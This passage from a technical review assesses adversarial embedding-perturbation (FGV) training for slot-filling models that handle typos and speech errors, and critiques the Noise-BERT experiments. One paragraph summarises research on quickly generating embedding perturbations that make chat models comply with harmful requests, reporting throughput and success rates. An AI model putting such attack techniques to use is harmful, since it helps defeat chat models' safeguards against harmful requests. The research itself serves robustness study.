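| Sajad U P | FGV | 0.01 | Whole email, apparently | 0.0006 (256 tokens) | Clean + 0.5 × perturbed |
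| Cohen and colleagues | Sign | 0.0001 | Each entry | 0.0028 | Perturbed only |
| Pan and colleagues | Sign, on the matrix | 0.0001 to 0.02, tuned | Each entry | 0.0032 to 0.64 | Clean and perturbed equally, plus contrastive |
| Hoque and colleagues | Sign | 0.1 | Each entry | 2.8 | 0.5 × clean + 0.5 × perturbed, every other epoch |

The longest step per token in the table is more than 4,000 times the shortest. The length of the embeddings also matters. Miyato and colleagues' step was about 2% as long as their embeddings. BERT's stored embeddings have an average length of about 1.4. If the Bengali models' embeddings are similar, Hoque and colleagues' perturbation was about twice as long as the embeddings it changed. Reporting the perturbation as a percentage of the embedding's length would be more useful.

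Cohen and colleagues tried a wide range of values with BERT and LoRA on 1,000 Banking77 examples. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 66.4%.

| ε | FGV step, accuracy (%) | Sign step, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 70.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 70.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 68.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.001 | 67.8 | 63.0 |
| 0.0001 | 66.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.00001 | 67.4 | 67.4 |

FGV was less sensitive to the choice of ε. Its accuracy was about the same at 0.1 and 1, and at smaller values its results were hard to tell from those of ordinary training. The sign step scored highest, but only at one value, and a tenfold increase from there took it below ordinary training. That top score, 72.9%, also appears among their main results for Banking77, so they seem to have chosen ε by its score on the test data, which would make the sign step look somewhat better than it is. Their pseudocode for FGV doesn't specify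 whether the length is for one sentence or the whole batch.

With sign steps of 0.1 per entry, one model performed close to chance, yet Hoque and colleagues used the same value and got working classifiers. The most likely reason is that they kept the clean loss in every update and left out the perturbation in half the epochs. They also had over 35,000 training examples. Keeping the clean loss is probably a sensible precaution for anyone unsure of the right ε.

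A reasonable way to choose ε for a new model is to start at around 1% of the typical length of a text's embeddings and compare that value with ones ten times larger and smaller on a validation set, which is labelled data kept out of both training and the final test. Miyato and colleagues chose ε this way, together with the dropout rate. For noisy text, the validation set should include real typos or transcripts, because the best ε for clean text may not be the best for noisy text.

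### What it costs

An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass, and an FGV step needs two of each. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass because it computes gradients for both the weights and each layer's output. If a forward pass is one unit, an ordinary fine-tuning step takes three units, and an FGV step that uses the plain sum of the clean and perturbed losses takes six. Training on the perturbed loss alone takes about five, because the first backward pass can skip the weight gradients.

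The measured slowdowns are less than double. Cohen and colleagues timed batches of 32 Banking77 sentences on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. With the second forward pass, a LoRA step took 163 milliseconds instead of 116, or 1.40 times as long. Steps with three other parameter-efficient methods took 1.27 to 1.37 times as long. The sentences are short and probably leave much of the GPU idle, so the slowdown may be closer to double with long texts or large models.

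Hoque and colleagues reported only 10 to 15% extra time per epoch, although a second pass in every other epoch should add about 50% to the arithmetic on average. Their other timings are also hard to reconcile. They reported two to three hours per epoch for ordinary training, but six to seven hours for the whole procedure, which trains five models on different parts of the data.

The second forward pass need not increase peak memory much. Cohen and colleagues measured a peak of 68.7 GiB, compared with 68.6 GiB for ordinary training. When the two losses are simply summed, the program can run the backward pass for the clean loss first, keep the gradients and discard the intermediate results before starting the second forward pass. Adding the losses first and running a single backward pass gives the same update, but requires holding the intermediate results of both forward passes in memory at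 once.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to calculate the perturbation without a backward pass. A linear regression predicts the input gradient from the vectors inside one of the model's middle layers, so the calculation needs only part of a forward pass. The method was tested on perturbations meant to make chat models comply with harmful requests. With sign steps on the open model Qwen3-4B, it produced 60.5 perturbations per second, compared with 5.1 using the backward pass, but the share that worked fell from 12.6% to 6.8%. Overall, the number of successful perturbations per second rose by 532%. With scaled gradients, as in FGV, the success rate fell from 9.7% to 4.2%.

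Ciosek and colleagues did not train models on these perturbations, and it's unclear how much computation that would save. The regression suits one fixed model and one kind of input, but training changes the model at every step, so the program would have to refit the regression regularly. FGV with the plain sum already needs the backward pass from the clean loss to update the weights, so the saving would come mainly when training on the perturbed loss alone.

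### Common coding errors

Most mistakes in this procedure are easy to miss because training still runs and the loss may still fall. Two quick checks catch many of them. With ε set to zero and dropout off, the two losses should be identical. With a very small ε, the increase in loss divided by ε should be close to the length of the gradient. In the worked example, this ratio is 0.624 at an ε of 0.01, and the gradient's length is 0.620.

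| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Moving against the gradient, for example by copying Miyato and colleagues' minus sign but using the gradient of the loss | The second loss is lower than the first (0.263 in the worked example, instead of 0.513) |
| Perturbing the embedding matrix and not restoring it | The embeddings drift with every batch, and the clean loss stalls or rises |
| Clearing the weight gradients between the two backward passes | The model trains on the perturbed loss alone, and accuracy on clean text may collapse at a large ε |
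| Leaving out, in the second pass, the mask that hides padding (filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long) | The losses differ even when ε is zero |
| Using fresh dropout in the second pass | The second loss is sometimes lower than the first, with no pattern |
| Dividing by a gradient of length zero, as happens at padding when each token has its own limit | The loss becomes "not a number" |
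| Measuring one length for the whole batch by accident | The rise in the loss shrinks as the batch grows |
| Not holding the perturbation constant | The losses look normal, but each step takes much more time and memory |
| Adding a very small perturbation in 16-bit arithmetic | The two losses are almost the same |

The last error is a particular risk with values as small as Cohen and colleagues' 0.0001. Many programs store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A typical entry in a BERT embedding is about 0.05, and bfloat16 numbers near that value are about 0.00024 apart. If a program adds 0.0001 to the entry, the sum usually rounds back to the original number, and the second pass repeats the first. Converting the embeddings to 32-bit numbers before adding the perturbation helps only if the layers that receive them also use 32 bits.

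## Why might training on perturbed embeddings help with misspelled or misheard words?

A typo also shifts the embeddings, but rarely in the same direction as the FGV perturbation. The usual argument is that training on the perturbation still helps because it makes the model less sensitive to small shifts in every direction. Hoque and colleagues, for example, chose sign steps to prepare their hate-speech classifier for typos, disguised words and inconsistent transliteration in YouTube comments. The argument is sound for small shifts, but most typos and misheard words probably cause large ones.

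### The gradient argument

1. With a small ε, the clean and perturbed losses add up to about 2L + ε‖g‖, so training that lowers the total also tends to shorten the input gradient g.
2. A real error that moves the embeddings by d changes the loss by about g · d.
3. This change is at most ‖g‖ × ‖d‖, whichever way d points. A shorter gradient therefore lowers the limit for every small error, including kinds that never appeared in training.

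If the gradient's length ‖g‖ is 5, a shift of length 0.1 can raise the loss by at most about 0.5. If training shortens the gradient to 2, that limit falls to about 0.2.

Experiments on image classifiers support the first step. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues trained small networks to sort photographs into ten classes in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). They trained some networks on clean and perturbed images, and others on clean images with a penalty on the length of the gradient. When the perturbation and the penalty had matching strengths, the two methods gave nearly the same accuracy, gradient length and vulnerability to attack. With either method, networks with shorter gradients were less vulnerable.

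There is some evidence for the third step too. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) reports that image classifiers coped better with both random noise and adversarial perturbations when trained with a penalty on the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) makes a similar theoretical case. In its experiments, though, accuracy on ordinary test data barely rose as the penalty grew, while resistance to adversarial perturbations kept improving. The paper says this is probably because ordinary data contain less noise than an attack adds. Accidental errors, at least small ones, may likewise leave less room for improvement than attacks do.

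### A short gradient can be misleading

The gradient of the loss can be short because the model is confident. With two labels, raising the probability of the correct one from 90% to 99% makes the gradient ten times shorter, even if a typo still moves the model's score just as far. The extra confidence helps somewhat, because it raises the correct label's score from 2.2 to 4.6. An error that lowers the score by 3 then no longer changes the answer, though one that lowers it by 5 still does. Ordinary training also makes a model more confident, so a shorter gradient after FGV training doesn't prove that the model has become less sensitive to its input.

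The gradient may also be short only near the training examples. In the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the average gradient got shorter on the training images during training but longer on the test images. Miyato and colleagues saw something similar with film reviews, where their adversarially trained model eventually began to overfit the perturbations too, so its loss on perturbed test reviews rose again. Virtual adversarial training, which also used the unlabelled reviews, kept that loss low. Such overfitting is a concern for anyone fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled requests.

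### What a real error does to the embeddings

The gradient argument applies to a real error only if the shift in the embeddings is small, the loss is nearly linear over that shift, and the right answer stays the same. The error must also leave the number of tokens unchanged. If a misspelling splits "Boston" into three tokens, the request has seven embeddings instead of five, and no vector d can be added to the original embeddings to produce the new ones. The extra tokens also change the position of every token after them.

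| Condition | "Bostpn" | "Austin" | "bossed in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of tokens | Usually broken | Holds | Broken |
| Small shift | Broken | Probably broken | Broken |
| Loss nearly linear | Unlikely | Uncertain | Unlikely |
| Right answer unchanged | Holds | Slot label holds, city does not | The user still wants Boston, but the text has no city |

Two BERT embeddings of average length at an angle of 45 to 90 degrees are 1.1 to 2.0 apart. For a five-token request, an ε of 1% of the embeddings' total length is about 0.03, so replacing even one token with another moves the embeddings roughly 35 to 60 times as far as the perturbation does. The embedding of "Austin" may be closer to that of "Boston" than most are, since both are cities, but it's unlikely to be within 0.03. Measured distances between clean and mistyped text appear later, alongside the cases where the method fails.

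The gradient at the clean embeddings is a poor predictor of the change in loss over such distances. In the two-label example with a probability of 90%, an error that lowers the score by 5 raises the loss by about 2.8, while the first-order estimate is 0.5.

A larger ε covers more of the distance, and the second forward pass then does more than penalize the gradient at the clean point, because it measures the loss farther from that point. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) suggests that this matters. It found that penalizing an image classifier's gradients only at the training points did little against adversarial examples, while penalizing them at nearby adversarial points as well worked better. This result is hard to reconcile with the close match that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found between the two methods, though the two papers used different penalties.

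But ε can't be made large enough to cover a whole word replacement, because the third condition applies to training too. A perturbation as long as the embeddings could turn one word into another with a different meaning, while the training label stayed the same.

Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic. They plotted the embeddings of questions from TREC, a question-classification dataset, together with versions containing character and word errors. The altered versions fell inside ellipses drawn around the clean questions, and the researchers argue that adversarial training prepares a model for everything inside such a region. However, the plot shows only two dimensions, and points that look close there can be far apart in the hundreds of dimensions it leaves out. Their sign step also moves each BERT embedding by a distance hundreds of times smaller than the typical distance between two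 words.

They accept that character edits that break up tokens fall outside the region. For those edits, they designed a variant, SDBN-h, that generates misspellings and uses the gradient to choose the most harmful ones. So their argument for shifting the embeddings covers only milder errors, not misspellings like "Bostpn".

In older models with a vocabulary of whole words, the shift could be even more drastic. Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2017), in *Robust Training under Linguistic Adversity*, tried spelling-level noise on a sentiment classifier. Nearly all the altered words were missing from the vocabulary, so the noise had much the same effect as deleting words, and they left it out of their results. Making a model stable around the embedding of "Boston" does not help it identify a deleted word.

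Adding just 1% of gradient-directed noise to the embeddings also cut the classifier's accuracy to the level of guessing. An ordinary model can therefore be very sensitive to small changes in the worst direction, though typos may not push the embeddings that way.

### Why random noise is weaker

Random noise tends to be less useful than the gradient, even if the aim is stability in every direction. In a space with n dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient averages only 1/n, which is why a random step hardly changed the loss of the restaurant request. Random steps also lower the loss about as often as they raise it, and these effects largely cancel over many training steps.

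But the same geometry weakens the case for FGV training. A small accidental error in a random direction would hardly change the loss either, so training would have little to fix. Real errors do harm because they move the embedding far, or because their direction is not random. Replacing "Boston" with fragments removes the information that marked the word as a city, which the answer depends on.

For their 2016 comparison with random noise, Miyato and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

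| Training | Unlabelled reviews used | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | 7.39% |
| Random perturbation | No | 7.20% |
| Adversarial (FGV) | No | 6.21% |
| Random perturbation | Yes | 6.78% |
| Virtual adversarial | Yes | 5.91% |

On the 25,000 test reviews, the model trained with random noise and no unlabelled data made about 48 fewer errors than the baseline, which could be a chance difference, while the model trained with FGV made about 295 fewer. Virtual adversarial training also used unlabelled reviews, so it should be compared with random noise that used them too, and it did clearly better. On DBpedia, where the task is to sort Wikipedia pages into categories, the methods ranked in the same order but the differences were small. The error rates were 0.90% for the baseline, 0.85% with random noise, 0.79% with FGV and 0.76% with virtual adversarial training.

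The test reviews contained no added errors, so these results don't show how well the method handles noisy text. Miyato and colleagues offered it "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier" because a perturbed embedding doesn't match any word. Regularizing means discouraging a model from fitting its training examples too closely, so that it does better on new ones. A typo replaces one set of vocabulary vectors with another, and perturbed embeddings almost never reach the new vectors.

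Later work makes the advantage of using the gradient look less certain. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of perturbation on BERT, using one or two gradient steps for the adversarial kind.

| Training | MNLI (inference) | DREAM (dialogue comprehension) | AlphaNLI (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
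| Random perturbation | 84.1 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 85.2 | 64.0 | 64.9 |

The gradient helped clearly only on MNLI. On HellaSWAG, another test of common sense, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 39.4% to 36.0%. Wu and colleagues found that on DREAM and HellaSWAG the perturbation misled the final classifier but hardly changed the vectors that BERT passes to it. They concluded that training helps only when the perturbation disturbs those vectors. Choosing perturbations to both disturb the vectors and raise the loss gave better results on all three tasks in the table. But choosing them only to disturb the vectors lowered MNLI accuracy to 83.5%, so the effect on the vectors can't fully explain when training helps.

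Random noise can also work better when training penalizes any change in the output. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) did this in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* with R3F, which compares the model's output probabilities with and without noise in the embeddings. On CoLA, the grammar test, RoBERTa-large scored 71.2 with R3F in the best of ten runs. The published scores were 71.1 for FreeLB and 70.6 for SMART, another method that searches for the worst perturbation. Careful ordinary fine-tuning reached 69.4.

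*Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) provides the mathematics behind this approach. For a small perturbation, the divergence between the model's outputs for the original and perturbed inputs depends on the square of the change, so rises and falls no longer cancel. Random noise therefore penalizes the model's average sensitivity over all directions, while virtual adversarial training penalizes its sensitivity in the worst direction. In experiments with BERT, which did not test typos, both methods did better than ordinary fine-tuning on text from new domains and on deliberately misleading examples.

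With two labels, only one direction in the embedding space matters to a first approximation, so random noise still produces on average only 1/3,840 of the worst-case divergence for the restaurant request. This makes the R3F result puzzling, especially since the noise had a size of only 0.00001 per entry. If a shift of length 1 along the gradient would change the score by 10, and the correct label had a probability of 90%, the penalty would be about a billionth. The runs also used 10% dropout, and if it removed different numbers in the two passes, most of the penalty probably came from dropout rather than the noise.

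### Other reasons the training might help

Training on perturbed embeddings may help by reducing overfitting. Miyato and colleagues had this explanation in mind, and it fits later results well. In *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017) used scaled-gradient perturbations to train a model that marks words as nouns, verbs and so on. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.35 points in languages with little training data, compared with 0.20 points in the others. In Romanian, one of the low-data languages, the baseline's loss on held-out text began to rise after 1,000 training iterations, even with dropout. With adversarial training, the loss kept falling until about 2,500. A model that overfits less may do better on noisy text merely because it does better on all new text.

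**Better embeddings of rare words.** The same experiments come closest to testing misspellings, because a misspelled word is usually one the model never saw in training. Yasunaga and colleagues grouped the test words by how often they appeared in the training data.

| Test words | Baseline accuracy | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| English, unseen | 92.25 | 92.01 |
| English, seen 1–10 times | 95.36 | 95.52 |
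| French, unseen | 87.64 | 87.92 |
| French, seen 1–10 times | 94.05 | 94.88 |
| English, next to an unseen word | 97.76 | 98.06 |
| French, next to an unseen word | 95.08 | 95.37 |

The gain on unseen French words was one word out of 356, and accuracy on unseen English words fell slightly. The neighbours of unseen words did a little better. If misspellings behave like unseen words, the training might help a model label "table" and "in" correctly next to "Bostpn", but not "Bostpn" itself. That would be a poor result for slot filling, where the misspelled word is often the one that matters. However, the unseen words were correctly spelled, and the tagger also read each word letter by letter, so the comparison with modern models is loose.

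Adversarial training changed the embeddings themselves. In Miyato and colleagues' baseline, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good", because the two appear in similar sentences. After adversarial training it was the 19th, while after training with random noise it was the sixth. Li and colleagues got a similar effect without using the gradient. When they trained on sentences with words replaced by near-synonyms, "inferior" dropped out of the three nearest neighbours of "superior". But better embeddings can't explain gains with LoRA or other methods that leave the embeddings fixed.

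Adversarial training may help by preserving general knowledge of language that the model learned in pretraining and that fine-tuning can erase. In *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021) fine-tuned BERT on four text-classification datasets, with and without adversarial training, then tested how well it represented syntax. After BERT was fine-tuned on film reviews, a simple classifier recovered the grammatical links between words from its final vectors with a score of 66.6. The score was 74.2 when fine-tuning included adversarial training, and 79.3 for BERT before any fine-tuning.

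Ebrahimi and colleagues' most striking result needs more caution, because they chose ε using the same collection of sentences on which they measured it. After ordinary fine-tuning on news articles, BERT chose the correct form of pronouns such as "herself" and "themselves" 65.0% of the time, compared with 90.7% after adversarial training. On a second collection, the figures were 95.0% and 98.1%. The adversarially trained models also used 20 gradient steps. With one step, the model stayed closer to the original BERT than ordinary fine-tuning did on three of the four datasets, but they did not run the syntax tests on it.

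Ebrahimi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning lets a few words dominate the model's representation of a sentence, such as "stunning" in a film review, and that adversarial training reduces their influence. A typo in one of those words would plausibly do less damage after adversarial training. But an adversarially trained model may do worse when an error changes the word order. When Ebrahimi and colleagues shuffled the words in a task that involved classifying sentences as subjective or objective, accuracy fell to 81.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, 77.7% after one-step adversarial training and 72.6% after 20-step adversarial training.

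If the benefit comes from retained knowledge, perturbations may be unnecessary. R3F also preserved more general knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning or SMART, without searching for the worst perturbation direction. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) describes a penalty that directly discourages fine-tuning from degrading the model's internal vectors. The penalty improved results across 13 tasks and on data unlike the training data.

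The explanations predict different results, so experiments on noisy text can help to separate them.

| Explanation | Where gains should appear | A useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter input gradient | Errors that move the embeddings only slightly | Random noise of the same length |
| Less overfitting | Clean and noisy text alike, mostly with few training examples | Stronger dropout or earlier stopping |
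| Better embeddings of rare words | Rare words spelled correctly | The same training with fixed embeddings |
| Retained knowledge of language | Errors that the surrounding words can make up for | A direct penalty on changes to the model's internal vectors |

Results would support the gradient argument only if the score on noisy text rose and the gap between the clean and noisy scores narrowed by more than it does with the controls.

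## What did the main experiment on noisy dialogue show?

The main test of FGV training on requests with typos and speech-recognition errors comes from the Noise-BERT paper, which Zhao and colleagues presented at ICASSP 2024, a signal-processing conference. On typos, Noise-BERT's F1 score was 3.5 points above that of the best earlier method in their comparison, and it fell by 8.2 points when they removed FGV. Some of the scores behind these figures are hard to reconcile with other results from the same research group, which weakens what looks like strong evidence for FGV. Another of the group's studies tested FGV alone and found gains of 1.3 to 3.6 points on typos, compared with 10 to 12 points from training on misspelled text.

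### The parts of Noise-BERT

FGV is only one part of the system, which first uses a program called NLPAug to make altered copies of the clean training requests. NLPAug adds, deletes or replaces letters, inserts or deletes words, swaps words for others that sound the same, and rewords whole sentences. For example, "Book a table in Boston" might become "book a tabke in Boston" or "book a table inn Boston".

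BERT then gets extra pretraining on this text, with two tasks. In the first, the program hides the slot values, such as "Boston", and BERT predicts them from the rest of the request. In the second, BERT classifies each request as clean or altered. The first task has a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4.

During fine-tuning, the clean and FGV losses together have a weight of 0.7, and a contrastive loss has the remaining 0.3. The contrastive loss pulls each request's vector towards the vector of its own altered copy and away from the vectors of other requests' altered copies.

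The model is therefore trained on misspellings and sound-alike words throughout, and FGV is used on top of this ordinary data augmentation. It's unclear exactly what the FGV step does. Zhao and colleagues don't give the value of ε, and they describe adding the perturbation to "the input" although their calculation starts from BERT's output vectors. If the perturbation is added to those vectors, it bypasses all of BERT's layers, and the second pass can't do much to train BERT to handle a changed input word.

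### The noisy requests

The typos and speech errors come from *RADDLE*, a benchmark for dialogue systems by Peng, Li and colleagues (2020). They took conversations about trains, hotels, restaurants and tourist attractions, and paid crowd workers to rewrite the users' messages in four ways: with typos, in different words, more briefly and more wordily. For the speech errors, they turned the messages into synthetic speech, added background noise and ran a speech recogniser on the result. The recogniser's word error rate was 30%, far above the single-digit rates they considered usual in quiet surroundings.

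RADDLE tests whole dialogue systems, so the Beijing group behind Noise-BERT had to label the slots. *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training* introduced a labelled set, Noise-SF, with 861 clean requests and five noisy versions of each. One typo version reads "i 'm loking for a musem to visit". In one speech version, "the cheap one" becomes "the chief one", and the model still has to label "chief" as a price.

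The typos changed 38.5% of the slot values and 62.6% of the other words, far more than the one word in ten that Zhu and colleagues altered in their reasoning tests. Speech errors changed 27.9% of the slot values and 17.4% of the other words. Crowd workers who are asked for typos probably make more of them than ordinary users do, though their typos should be more realistic than random letter changes.

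Zhao and colleagues also tested mixtures of noise on Snips, the set of voice-assistant commands. They used a program called TextFlint to add various combinations of typos, speech-like word errors and irrelevant sentences.

### The methods it had to beat

Two of the baselines were designed for noisy text, and neither uses the input gradient. Noise-aware training, or *NAT* (Namysl, Behnke and Köhler, 2020), randomly inserts, deletes and replaces letters in the training text. One version adds the loss on the misspelled text to the loss on the clean text. FGV training does the same, but with shifted embeddings instead of misspelled text. The other version of NAT penalizes differences between the model's output probabilities for the clean and misspelled text.

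Namysl and colleagues knew of work by Miyato, Yasunaga and others on perturbing embeddings. They altered the text instead because, when perturbing embeddings, "we do not have a good intuition how it changes the meaning" of the text.

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *PSSAT*, generated more natural noise. They trained BART, a model that can fill gaps in text, on Twitter posts, then used it to replace parts of the training requests with text in a similar style. They kept only the resulting requests for which a slot-filling model's labels matched the expected ones.

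### Results against the baselines

The table gives F1 scores on RADDLE. The NAT column is for the version that compares output probabilities, which did slightly better on average.

| Test text | NAT | PSSAT | Noise-BERT | Lead over PSSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.02 | 95.83 | 96.16 ± 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Typos | 64.86 | 67.65 | 71.15 ± 1.2 | 3.50 |
| Speech errors | 82.71 | 83.67 | 84.72 ± 1.1 | 1.05 |
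| Different words | 87.47 | 89.31 | 90.27 ± 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Shorter | 87.36 | 86.79 | 88.74 ± 0.7 | 1.95 |
| Wordier | 83.02 | 82.94 | 84.89 ± 0.6 | 1.95 |
| Average of the five noisy sets | 81.08 | 82.07 | 83.95 ± 0.8 | 1.88 |

Zhao and colleagues report a 5.2% gain on typos relative to PSSAT's score. That is 3.5 F1 points, about three times the reported spread. The gain on speech errors is 1.05 points, about the same as the spread, so it could easily be chance.

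Typos did by far the most damage to every system, and paraphrases did little. Recent models show a similar pattern. In 2026, Romanou and colleagues found that changes to a prompt's surface form did the most harm, while paraphrases written by a language model were comparatively harmless.

Noise-BERT also did better than PSSAT on the mixtures in Snips.

| Mixture | PSSAT | Noise-BERT |
|---|---|---|
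| Typos and speech-like errors | 44.55 | 48.86 |
| Typos and irrelevant sentences | 54.34 | 59.09 |
| Speech-like errors and irrelevant sentences | 51.86 | 54.42 |
| All three | 36.67 | 41.41 |

The gains are larger here, at 2.6 to 4.8 points, but Zhao and colleagues did not repeat this test without FGV, so any part of the system could have produced the improvement. The model is still far from reliable on such text.

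### Were the baselines strong enough?

The PSSAT scores in this comparison are lower than those Dong and colleagues originally reported with BERT, which were 96.4 on clean text, 85.6 on speech errors, 91.5 on paraphrases, 89.7 on shorter requests and 85.8 on wordier ones. All five original scores are higher than Noise-BERT's. Zhao and colleagues say they ran PSSAT with its authors' code, and three of those authors also worked on Noise-BERT, so it's odd that the method did worse here.

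The original PSSAT experiments did not include typos, but *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs*, by Dong and colleagues, lists a typo score of 68.34 for PSSAT. If all the PSSAT scores are taken from that paper, PSSAT averages 84.2 over the five kinds of noise, slightly above Noise-BERT's 83.95. Noise-BERT would then lead only on typos, by 2.8 points.

The NAT baseline looks weaker still. In *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training*, a version of NAT's random letter changes scored 76.3 on typos with an LSTM and 78.0 with BERT. The two NAT versions in the Noise-BERT comparison scored only 64.7 and 64.9, about the same as an LSTM with no noise training (64.3). Their scores on reworded requests closely match the LSTM results in the PSSAT work, so Zhao and colleagues were probably comparing a BERT system with NAT on an LSTM, an older kind of network.

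They also left out a stronger competitor from their own group. In *DemoNSF*, Dong, Hui and colleagues (2023) trained T5, a text-generating model, on three exercises, including restoring misspelled requests. They also put similar noisy examples with labelled slots before each request. The system used no gradient perturbation and scored 76.6 on typos and 87.6 on speech errors, with an average of 85.2 over the five kinds of noise. Noise-BERT scored higher on clean text, paraphrases and wordier requests. Most of DemoNSF's gain on typos seems to come from the noisy examples, which alone raised T5's score from 62.4 to 76.4.

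These studies use different models and perhaps not the exact same test sets, so small gaps in their results mean little. But a gap of five to seven points on typos is hard to dismiss, and it favours methods that train on altered text.

### Removing FGV

Noise-BERT has many parts besides FGV, so comparing it with PSSAT can't show how much FGV contributed. To measure that, Zhao and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much the result changes. The last row of the table is an ordinary BERT slot-filling model with no noise training, from *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training*.

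| Version | Clean | Typos | Speech errors | Average of the five noisy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Noise-BERT | 96.16 | 71.15 | 84.72 | 83.95 |
| Without FGV | 91.52 | 62.96 | 80.37 | 78.10 |
| Without either pretraining task | 91.37 | 64.24 | 79.45 | 78.25 |
| Without predicting hidden slot values | 92.46 | 64.75 | 80.46 | 79.22 |
| Without telling clean from noisy | 92.67 | 65.42 | 79.54 | 78.69 |
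| Without the contrastive loss | 93.16 | 65.11 | 81.26 | 79.66 |
| Ordinary BERT | 96.2 | 67.6 | 82.8 | 82.6 |

Removing FGV lowered the average by 5.85 points, the largest drop, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that adversarial training matters most. However, removing the two pretraining tasks lowered it by 5.70 points. The 0.15-point difference is much smaller than the spread. The pretraining tasks mattered more on clean text and speech errors, and FGV was clearly ahead only on typos.

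Much of FGV's apparent benefit is also unrelated to noise. It raised the score by 8.2 points on typos, but also by 4.6 points on clean text. The gap between the two narrowed by 3.6 points, which is some evidence that FGV makes a model less sensitive to misspellings. On speech errors, the gain was 4.4 points, slightly less than on clean text, so that gap did not narrow.

A bigger problem is that every reduced version scored below NAT, PSSAT and the ordinary BERT model, both on clean text and on average. The version without FGV still had the altered training text, both pretraining tasks and the contrastive loss. According to these figures, that extra training lowered BERT's average score by 4.5 points, and adding FGV more than reversed that drop.

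The drops are also too large to be the separate contributions of the parts. The drops from removing FGV, the pretraining tasks and the contrastive loss add up to 15.8 points. If each part contributed that much independently, the model would score about 68 without any of them, far below ordinary BERT's 82.6. The parts must depend on one another, or something else went wrong in the reduced versions.

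Some of the drop may come from a change in the balance of the losses rather than from removing the perturbation itself. Early in fine-tuning, the clean and perturbed losses are probably similar in size, so removing the perturbed one roughly halves the total slot loss. Unless Zhao and colleagues changed the weights, which they don't mention, the contrastive loss then counts for about twice as much relative to the slot loss. A fairer test would replace the FGV loss with a second copy of the clean loss, or with the loss after a random perturbation of the same length.

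Noise-BERT may also use a weaker slot-filling design than the ordinary BERT model in the table. Zhao and colleagues describe a classifier that uses relations between words to pick out candidate slot values. W2NER, another baseline, works in a similar way and scored only 85.74 on clean text. A weak starting point would help explain why every part of Noise-BERT seems so useful. In that case, FGV might do much less for a standard model.

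### FGV on its own

*Towards Robust and Generalizable Training* tested ordinary BERT with FGV as the only addition, which Zhao and colleagues did not do. It labels this method "adversarial attack" and compares it with eight other ways of altering the training input, each used alone, on the Noise-SF requests. The table shows the version that adds the clean and perturbed losses with equal weight.

| Model | Added training | Clean | Typos | Speech errors | Average of the five noisy sets |
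|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | None | 95.8 | 64.3 | 82.1 | 80.5 |
| LSTM | FGV | 96.7 | 67.9 | 84.0 | 82.9 |
| LSTM | Erasing random words' vectors | 96.5 | 70.9 | 84.7 | 83.5 |
| LSTM | Random letter changes | 96.0 | 76.3 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| BERT | None | 96.2 | 67.6 | 82.8 | 82.6 |
| BERT | FGV | 96.4 | 68.9 | 83.8 | 83.1 |
| BERT | Sound-alike words | 95.8 | 72.3 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| BERT | Random letter changes | 96.0 | 78.0 | 85.0 | 84.7 |

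FGV helped only a little. With BERT, it added 1.3 points on typos and 1.0 on speech errors. These figures are averages of three runs with no reported spread, and both gains are about as large as the spread in the Noise-BERT results. The 8.2 points in the Noise-BERT ablation are more than six times the gain on typos here.

The LSTM with ordinary word embeddings is probably the better test of the method as described so far, because the perturbation shifts the vectors for individual words. The other model uses BERT as the embedding layer beneath an LSTM, and the perturbation most likely goes into BERT's output. With the ordinary embeddings, FGV added 3.6 points on typos and 1.9 on speech errors.

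Random changes to the vectors did at least as well as FGV. Setting the vectors of randomly chosen words to zero raised the LSTM's typo score by 6.6 points, almost twice as much as FGV did. It also narrowed the gap between clean text and typos by 5.9 points, compared with 2.7 for FGV. These results weaken the argument that the gradient's direction prepares a model for typos. A model trained with some words missing learns to rely on the rest of the sentence, which is probably closer to what it must do when a typo splits "Boston" into unfamiliar fragments.

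With the LSTM, FGV raised the score on paraphrased sentences from 88.1 to 90.6, while random letter changes lowered it slightly. Neither method helped BERT on paraphrases. BERT already takes the context of each word into account, which may leave FGV with less to add.

This study also gives no value for ε, so a better value might have produced larger gains. The comparison is still more informative than the Noise-BERT ablation because it starts from a working model and adds one thing at a time.

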